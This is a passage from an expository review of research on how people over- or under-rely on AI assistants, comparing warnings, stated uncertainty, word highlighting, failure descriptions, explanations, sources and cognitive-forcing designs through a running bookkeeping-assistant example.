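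A later meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Peter Hancock, 2021), combined 65 articles on AI more broadly. This time, characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all significantly predicted trust. The individual predictors included reliability, but also some unrelated to the AI's performance. In *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk about these results, Hancock nevertheless called rigorous research on the subject "threadbare". *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviewed 40 articles on chatbots and found that they defined and measured trust inconsistently, so an average across them would mix different things.

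### Differences between users

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how trust in language models varies with the task and the user. The available evidence mostly concerns how much people trust AI rather than how accurately they judge its abilities.

The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that people who know more about the subject or the technology generally trust AI more. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they knew a topic well were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expertise may therefore increase users' trust without improving their ability to spot errors. However, self-rated expertise is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, and an accountant who knows the deadline would catch Tally's mistake.

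Mao and colleagues measured AI literacy with a test rather than a self-rating. People with higher scores responded more strongly to the panel with three functions, recognising that it did more than the panel with one. But the study didn't examine whether they were better at judging the accuracy of its output. The literacy analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated.

Need for cognition is the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. It could plausibly affect reliance without affecting belief, though Hancock and colleagues give no effect size for it. In the earlier example, where an error cost $20 and checking cost $5, Rosa's threshold for leaving an answer unchecked was 75 percent. If she enjoys looking things up, and checking feels like only $2, the threshold rises to 90 percent. She would then check more answers than a colleague who has the same opinion of Tally but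 doesn't enjoy checking.

Confidence in one's own ability can have a similar effect. Suppose Rosa correctly expects Tally to get 80 percent of expense categories right, but thinks she would get 90 percent right herself when she would actually get 70. She will reject good advice even though her estimate of Tally is accurate.

The effect of frequent use is harder to interpret. The healthcare review reports that trust can rise with experience and then fall with more experience. But people who think little of an assistant tend to stop using it, so a survey of its regular users may find high trust even if nobody's opinion has improved. Researchers can avoid this problem by following everyone who starts using an assistant, including those who stop.

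Culture may also matter. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot studies, found that human-likeness influenced trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less in more individualistic cultures. Such broad categories can hide a lot of variation. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' tentative results from Brazil and Japan, some human-like designs lowered trust in Japan.

### Setting expectations, practice and training

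Developers can try to correct people's beliefs about an assistant before those people start using it, rather than adding a warning to each answer. The simplest way is to tell them what to expect. If Tally's maker announced that Tally is right 80 percent of the time, someone who expected 95 percent could correct an overestimate of 15 points. But they would be equally confident in every answer, so their AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. If the maker instead gave Tally's accuracy for each task (99 percent for invoice totals, 81 for tax rules and 60 for deadlines), a user who believed the figures and asked about each task equally often would have an AUC of 0.77.

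People may not believe such figures, however. Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which stated accuracy and observed accuracy had different effects on trust. Some of the robot studies suggest that prior information has limited influence. In one, people watched film clips that showed robots as either trustworthy or threatening, then saw a real robot hold a conversation. Neither group's ratings of its competence changed significantly. In another, people rated a robot as more competent after it had guided them along a route than after it had described its own characteristics and limitations. Neither study tested whether people could predict when the robot would fail. Chen and colleagues came closer, finding that a video about language models as machines made viewers less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

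Practice with feedback has better support. In the virtual emergency, one attempt with a visible result produced a 47-point gap between use of good and bad robots. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that reliance followed accuracy only when people got feedback. But the robot in the maze always performed the same way, while an assistant's accuracy varies by task, which is harder to learn. Even after 60 decisions with feedback, 27 to 45 percent of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did not find the best way to divide easy and hard problems between the person and the AI.

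Practice should therefore cover each task separately. If Rosa tried ten questions of each kind and saw the correct answers, she would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no errors on invoice totals, but less than a 1 percent chance of seeing none on deadlines, so she would quickly learn to be careful with deadlines. The questions also need to be typical. If the trainer picked mostly questions that Tally gets wrong, to make the lesson memorable, Rosa might learn to distrust it on everything. The "hot" and "cold" experiment suggests another risk, that ordinary performance may look unusually good straight after a run of failures.

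Literacy training has less evidence to support it. Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed people's use of human-like language about AI, but not how human-like they said it was or how much they trusted it. Someone who judged the training by how participants talked about AI would have thought it had worked. Training could also raise trust, because people with more technical knowledge generally trust AI more.

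Lower trust would not prove success either. Suppose a course taught Rosa that language models make things up, and her expectation of Tally fell from 80 to 70 percent on every task. Her overestimate on deadlines would shrink from 20 points to 10, but her underestimates would grow from 1 point to 11 on tax rules and from 19 to 29 on totals. Her average error across the three tasks would rise from 13 points to 17, and she would still not know which answers to check.

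## Warnings, stated uncertainty and descriptions of likely errors

Most chat assistants already carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Developers can also give users more specific information, such as how confident the model is in a particular answer, which words in that answer are doubtful, or which kinds of question the model often gets wrong. Each remedy would have to change the user's thinking in a different way.

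| Remedy | What Rosa might see in Tally | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Tally can make mistakes." | Her expectation for every answer, or her habit of not checking |
| Uncertainty about one answer | "I'm not sure, but I think it's the 30th." | Her expectation for this answer compared with others |
| Uncertainty about single words | The date in red | Which part of the answer she checks |
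| Description of likely errors | "Tally gets 40 percent of filing deadlines wrong." | Her expectation for this kind of question |

A general warning is the least informative kind because it is the same on right and wrong answers, so Rosa can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. It can help only if she expects too much of Tally in general, or if it prompts her to check answers she would otherwise accept.

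### The standard warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the study, 186 medical students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answers. They changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

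This result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The confidence interval for the rate with the warning is wide, from about 8 to 32 percent. The students also followed so little advice that a warning could hardly have reduced it much further, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with them was already about as low as it could go. The researchers had also made every case ambiguous on purpose, so the experiment can show whether the warning changed how much advice students took, but not whether it would have helped them reject bad advice.

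Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tried the same notice on American adults who had just read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, written mostly by ChatGPT. The notice had no significant effect on their trust in AI-generated information or their agreement with the article's claims. Another group first read a 174-word passage on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. They trusted such text less than people who had not read the passage did, but the article influenced them about as much.

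A second experiment added a more specific correction. After the article, some participants read the main criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. This correction significantly reduced the article's influence (d = 0.36). A longer version of the general passage about AI did not (d = 0.25, p = 0.071), though the two effects did not differ significantly. The article's influence was no longer detectable only in the group that got both.

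So people can think less of AI in general and still accept what they have just read from it. Spearing and colleagues suggest their participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. Rosa would have the same problem if a warning made her suspicious of Tally but she had nowhere to look up the deadline.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers

Bo and colleagues compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question once, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

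A control group saw the advice as it was. The other groups each saw it with one change:

- **Disclaimer.** The advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", since the assistant might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting.** Words that the model had been unsure of were red, and words it had been slightly unsure of were pink.
- **Implied answer.** The advice argued for an option without naming it, or gave the steps of an estimate without the final calculation.

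The implied answer gives users no information about errors. It only makes them do some of the work before they can follow the advice.

The table shows the reliance rates. For the jars, people counted as following advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last column, calculated from the two rates, shows how much more often people followed good advice than bad.

| Task | Version | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice rejected (RSR) | ARR | Good minus bad advice followed |
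|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 10 points |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 27 points |
| | Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 14 points |
| | Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Jars | Control | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | 19 points |
| | Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 | 21 points |
| | Highlighting | 80% | 42% | 1.37 | 22 points |
| | Implied answer | 45% | 55% | 1.01 | 0 points |

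On the logic questions, people followed bad advice less often with each of the three interventions. With highlighting and implied answers, they also seemed to follow good advice less often, though these drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = 0.04).

Nothing significantly improved the ratio on the jars. With implied answers, people followed good and bad advice equally often, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the calculation. Highlighting made people hesitate, and the share who almost completely adopted good advice fell from 47 to 30 percent.

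The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than its p-value suggests. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because the paper reports 0.5 where two groups followed good advice equally often, and a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the disclaimer's p-value, to 0.08. The team also made 12 comparisons between the ratio and the control group's, across tasks, interventions and definitions of following, and the disclaimer's was the only significant improvement. All the logic results come from only two questions.

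No intervention significantly changed how well people did, either. Across all groups, participants got 36 percent of the logic questions right at first and 46 percent after the model's advice. They could have reached 62 percent by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one (p = 0.02). Within individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting. The disclaimer had a better result among people who followed the advice, since their confidence rose less when the advice was bad. With implied answers, confidence on the jar task rose more after right decisions than after wrong ones.

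People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, yet they still gained more confidence from their wrong decisions than from their right ones. A survey of their opinions alone would have made highlighting appear to reduce overestimates.

### Why the results on disclaimers differ

Bo and colleagues' disclaimer seemed to help on one task, while the standard ChatGPT notice had no effect in two other studies. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A logic question contains everything a careful reader needs to test an argument, so people can act on a reminder to verify. By contrast, most of the beans in a photographed jar are out of sight, the medical cases had no wrong diagnosis to find, and the economics article required outside knowledge.

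This explanation assumes that the disclaimer made people examine the advice more closely, but the timing data don't support that. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did. People with highlighting or implied answers spent longer but showed no significant improvement in the ratio.

Bo and colleagues' experiment also had more room to reduce reliance on bad advice. Its control group followed 56 percent of the bad advice on the logic questions, while the medical students followed only about 15 percent of all advice.

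Novelty may matter too. Bo and colleagues used an unfamiliar disclaimer, placed at the end of the advice itself, to ask people to do something. Many participants in the other two studies had probably seen ChatGPT's notice before and learned to ignore it. Bo and colleagues expect their own disclaimer to lose its effect with repetition, known as alarm fatigue, and think such messages may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw it only four times. None of the three studies varied how often people saw a warning, so they don't establish how quickly the effect would fade or whether novelty explains it.

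Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they covered. They add that an organisation may post a disclaimer while advertising its assistant as reliable, which could cancel out any doubt the disclaimer raises. A general warning is easy to add, but a developer shouldn't count on it to correct an overestimate.

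### Uncertainty about one answer

Phrases that express doubt about a particular answer have much larger effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 92 percent relied on one that began "I'm completely sure it's". The effects of phrases in between were less predictable. 52 percent relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 percent on one that began "I'm fairly sure it's", although few writers would intend a difference between the two. A developer who wants to express a 70 percent chance in words therefore has to test the words on users.

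Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how expressions of doubt in AI answers affect people's accuracy. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A control group saw AI answers without expressions of doubt, and the fourth group had no AI.

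People in the control group agreed with the AI 81 percent of the time and answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, agreement fell to 75 percent and accuracy rose to 73 percent, and both changes were significant. When it expressed doubt impersonally, agreement was 78 percent and accuracy was 68 percent, neither significantly different from the control group. People who answered without AI were the most accurate, at 74 percent.

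The researchers added the doubt at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. Accuracy could still rise because the AI was a poor source, and anything that led people to use other sources was likely to help. In the first-person group, people were more likely to report searching the internet when an answer expressed doubt (34 percent) than when it did not (23 percent). An exploratory analysis separates the results for correct and incorrect AI answers.

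| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt in this answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, doubt in this answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt in this answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, doubt in this answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Control group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

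First-person doubt cost people 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the average effect of adding doubt at random is

change in accuracy = 8.4(1 − p) − 3.0p

This is positive only if *p* is below 8.4/11.4, or about 74 percent. For the impersonal phrases, the limit is about 57 percent. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, random first-person doubt would lower people's accuracy by about 2.4 points and random impersonal doubt by about 10 points. These are rough figures from small groups, but they show why a phrase that helped people in this experiment could make them less accurate when a better assistant uses it.

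Much of the first-person group's advantage over the control group also appeared on answers that expressed no doubt. Seeing doubt expressed in some answers may have made people more careful with the rest, as a general warning is supposed to do. The group may also have been slightly better at the task by chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect. But when they compared the two wordings directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Willingness to use the system did differ, averaging 2.9 out of 5 with first-person doubt and 3.4 with impersonal doubt. Being less willing to use an AI that is wrong half the time is reasonable, but the same wording could drive people away from one that is usually right.

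### Does stated uncertainty track error?

To do better than random doubt, an assistant must express doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an assistant says "I'm not sure" on 60 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Its doubt has an AUC of 0.75, which is typical of language models' confidence on factual questions.

| Tally's accuracy | When it expresses doubt | Wrong among doubtful answers | Wrong among the rest |
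|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | At random | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | On 60% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 60% | 10% |
| 95% | On 60% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 24% | 2% |

In the second row, Rosa can find 60 percent of the errors by checking only the doubtful answers, which make up a fifth of the total. In the third row, the doubt separates right answers from wrong ones just as well, but about three in four doubtful answers are right because errors are now rare. She might reasonably keep checking them, since they are still about ten times as likely to be wrong as the others, or she might get tired of false alarms and stop.

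A developer can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then the probability that the answer is correct. Some models' figures match their accuracy much better than others'. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 102 questions each about charts and tables in images.

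| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 points |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 points |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 points |

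GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98 percent, but GPT got about one answer in 34 wrong and Gemini about one in six. Four of the six models reported less confidence than their accuracy justified, so a user who took their figures literally would underestimate them.

In a second test, six models (five of them also in the table) had to find facts in a folder of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, depending on the model. Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so users couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

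*ConfidenceBench* gives a more favourable picture of some models. On its 200 multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by the one person who took the test. But five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 they could have got by guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would get if it claimed to be certain of every answer and was wrong on 37 percent of them.

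Gemini 3.1 Pro was thus among the best calibrated models on one test and the most overconfident on another. The tests used different questions and instructions, since *ConfidenceBench* defined 25 as a random guess in its instructions to models. Good calibration on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be accurate on questions about sales tax.

A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on very hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and state its chance for each. For the 87 that remained after an audit, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.714. The AUC might be higher for a more varied set of problems, because the model had already left out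 those it thought it would probably fail to settle.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour consistently, cites evidence that a model's confidence can become less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good outputs. Changing the prompt may help. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that listing plausible wrong answers alongside the question reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of older models by up to 90 percent. But a developer who doesn't know the answer would first need a way to generate such a list.

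Even well-calibrated confidence has to reach the user in a form they understand, such as the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

### Confidence in a word and confidence in a claim

Highlighting specific words could be more useful than expressing doubt about a whole answer, because it shows which part needs checking. However, the probability a model assigns to a word is not its probability that a claim is true. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if its log probability was below −1, and pink if it was between −1 and −0.5. In natural logarithms, these limits correspond to probabilities of about 37 and 61 percent.

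Suppose Tally could begin its answer about the deadline in three ways: "The return is due" (40 percent), "You must file" (35 percent) or "Submit it" (25 percent). After any of these, it gives the 30th with a probability of 95 percent. The first word will be pink or red because other words were also likely, so Rosa would look there, although the choice of wording makes no difference to her. The date, which is wrong, will have no colour.

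Kim and colleagues also argue that the likelihood of generating a particular text may not be what users understand by uncertainty, and that the chance that the answer is correct would be more useful to them. Bo and colleagues told participants that the colours showed degrees of uncertainty, but not how the coloured words had been chosen. Participants could easily have taken red to mean that a statement was probably false.

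This may help explain why highlighting did so little for the logic questions, where a mistake usually lies in how an argument fits together rather than in a single word. A doubtful inference is harder to mark or look up than a doubtful fact. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information.

One way to estimate confidence in a claim is to ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Blanchard and colleagues single out a method of this kind, called semantic entropy. In its simplest form it is

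semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning *k*. If Tally gives the 30th in five answers out of ten and the 20th in the other five, the entropy is 0.69, however it words them. If all ten give the 30th, the entropy is zero. A developer could then highlight the date only when the entropy is high.

This solves the problem of wording, but it can detect only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned the wrong deadline may give it every time, and its entropy will then be zero even though all its answers are wrong.

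### Descriptions of where the assistant fails

Testers can find the kinds of question an assistant gets wrong and describe them to users, without relying on the model to recognise its own mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another had a mock AI, and a third had the AI and, on some items, a short description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

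Participants who used the AI were told it was 90 percent accurate. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five from one difficult category and one of five from another. The descriptions appeared only on the ten difficult items.

People with the descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people already labelled about 90 percent correctly on their own. The comparison that matters most for a developer is with people who had the AI without descriptions, and people with the descriptions did not do significantly better than them overall. Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains, which is more than these results support.

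The clearest success was with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only its answer tended to accept it and did worse than people without AI. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people without AI, and could tell the birds apart once they had a reason to look.

In the fake-review task, the descriptions didn't help people on the difficult items. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. But each review was either real or fake, so even an AI that is right 20 percent of the time is informative. Reversing its answer on all ten difficult items and following it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right. Following it throughout would have got 22, and participants averaged less than that. A better description for this task might have told people what to do, for example "choose the opposite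 answer."

In all three tasks, ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again were about the same with and without the descriptions. This is desirable, because a remedy should correct expectations about particular items without lowering people's opinion of everything else. But each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

It is uncertain how well this would work for a chat assistant. The mock AI had two weak spots, and the interface showed the relevant description when it was needed. A language model gets far more kinds of question, and its weak spots can change with each update. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and that users can act on.

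A small bookkeeping assistant comes closer to those conditions. When an error costs $20 and a check costs $5, Rosa still leaves an answer unchecked only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. If she knows only that Tally is right 80 percent of the time on average, she will check nothing. If Tally's maker gives her its accuracy on each task, she will check the deadlines, where it is right 60 percent of the time, but not the tax rules or invoice totals. Each deadline check costs her $5 and saves an expected $8 in errors.

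## Explanations, sources and prompts to think first

Knowing which answers to check helps Rosa only if she checks them. Developers can also change how people examine an answer by adding an explanation or sources, or by making users think before they can accept it.

### Why explanations can backfire

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Suppose Tally says the return is due on the 30th because quarterly filers have until the end of the following month. That sounds plausible, but to check it Rosa has to look up the rule, which she could have done without the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

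An explanation can affect whether Rosa checks an answer by changing her confidence in it or the cost of checking it. She checks deadlines because she expects Tally to get only 60 percent of them right, which is below her threshold of 75 percent. If a fluent explanation raises her confidence to 85 percent, she stops checking. But if the explanation also quotes the rule and gives its location, a check costs $1 instead of $5. An error still costs $20, so her threshold rises to 95 percent and she checks even at 85 percent confidence.

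In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as the task itself.

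They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

On the largest mazes, highlighting clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion fell by a factor of almost six, which would take someone from accepting half of them to about 15 percent. Highlighting had no clear effect on small or medium mazes, though the estimate for medium mazes was too uncertain to rule out a large effect. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation,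 even on the largest mazes. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But the program could change the colour only because it had information about where the AI had gone wrong. A chat assistant that could find its own mistakes so reliably could correct them instead of just marking them.

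The main analyses covered only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether people also rejected more right ones. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting raised overall accuracy on the largest mazes, so any loss there from rejecting right suggestions was smaller than the gain from rejecting wrong ones.

The evidence is weaker for text. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the text behind the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the task was too easy, because many people skimmed for the answer. That may be right, but testing the theory requires measuring effort in advance. Otherwise, a failure can be explained afterwards by calling the task too easy.

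### Explanations and sources in chat answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the explanations that chat assistants give. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 cases when it was wrong.

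Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. In this small sample, questioning the assistant raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers.

Explanations, sources and contradictions all seemed to affect what people believed, so the team tested them in a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some of Theta's answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

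The table shows how often people's answers matched Theta's. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how many questions people would get right if they responded the same way and Theta were right 50 or 95 percent of the time.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy, Theta at 50% | People's accuracy, Theta at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
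| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 77% |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

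Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which is why the team warns that they increase overreliance. But agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and less than 5 for wrong ones, so explanations didn't make people less accurate overall. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

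Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but people followed fewer right answers than when they also had an explanation. By these figures, sources alone give better results than sources with an explanation only if the assistant is right less than 57 percent of the time. A developer with an accurate assistant should therefore keep the explanation and add sources to it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83 percent of the other wrong answers that came with explanations (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the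 gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

### Do users open the sources?

Of the 308 participants in the experiment, 189 never clicked on a source and 45 did so every time they had the chance. Participants opened at least one source for 26 percent of the answers that included sources. In the think-aloud study, with a researcher present, the figure was 64 percent.

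People who opened a source did better, but many still followed Theta's mistakes. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24 percent if they didn't. Those who opened one also spent about a minute longer on the question. The sources alone may not explain the difference in accuracy, because people chose whether to open them, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

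All the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a source fails to support the claim. In the think-aloud study, one participant became less confident after finding that some links were broken or irrelevant, but only people who open the links can react this way. Several people in the experiment said that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible, so a useless link may harm users who don't open it.

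A small pilot study gives more direct evidence. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people a chatbot's recommendation that misstated a fact from its supporting source. Only one identified the error. Six identified a different error, in which the recommendation broke a requirement they had in front of them. This error was easier to check because they didn't need to open anything.

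The same problem arose in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada, where the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. If Tally quoted the sentence that gives the deadline, with a link to the tax authority's page, Rosa could compare that sentence with Tally's answer in seconds. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation or making them more prominent, though they did not test either change.

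### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- **Answering first.** People made their own decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
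- **Waiting.** The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Asking for advice.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient 75 percent of the time. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence, or had no AI.

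The table gives the results for picking the ingredient. The researchers didn't publish the figures in the last row, which are approximate and derived from the other figures.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
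| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing substantially reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than people without AI in cases the AI got wrong. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was no better than with an immediate explanation.

Cognitive forcing would help less with a more accurate assistant. If it raises people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, forcing would lower people's accuracy by about 4 points. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are rounded and people might respond differently to a better AI, but it suggests using cognitive forcing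 only for questions that the assistant often gets wrong. The implied answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment, which left people to work out the conclusion themselves, had a similar drawback on the jar task.

Forcing also takes time. If Rosa asked Tally 40 questions a day, a 30-second wait for each would take 20 minutes. The study doesn't report how much time the other two versions added. The three versions didn't differ significantly in their results, so there is no evidence that waiting works better than a button.

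People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average ratings were also lower for trust (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for immediate explanations) and willingness to use the system frequently (3.6 compared with 3.8), but neither difference was significant. The researchers' warning that people dislike the most effective designs relies partly on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. Developers who choose the design that users say they prefer could therefore pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

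Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Among those with a high need, forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77 to 57 percent. Among those with a low need, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not significant. Participants with a low need followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they more often picked a different wrong ingredient.

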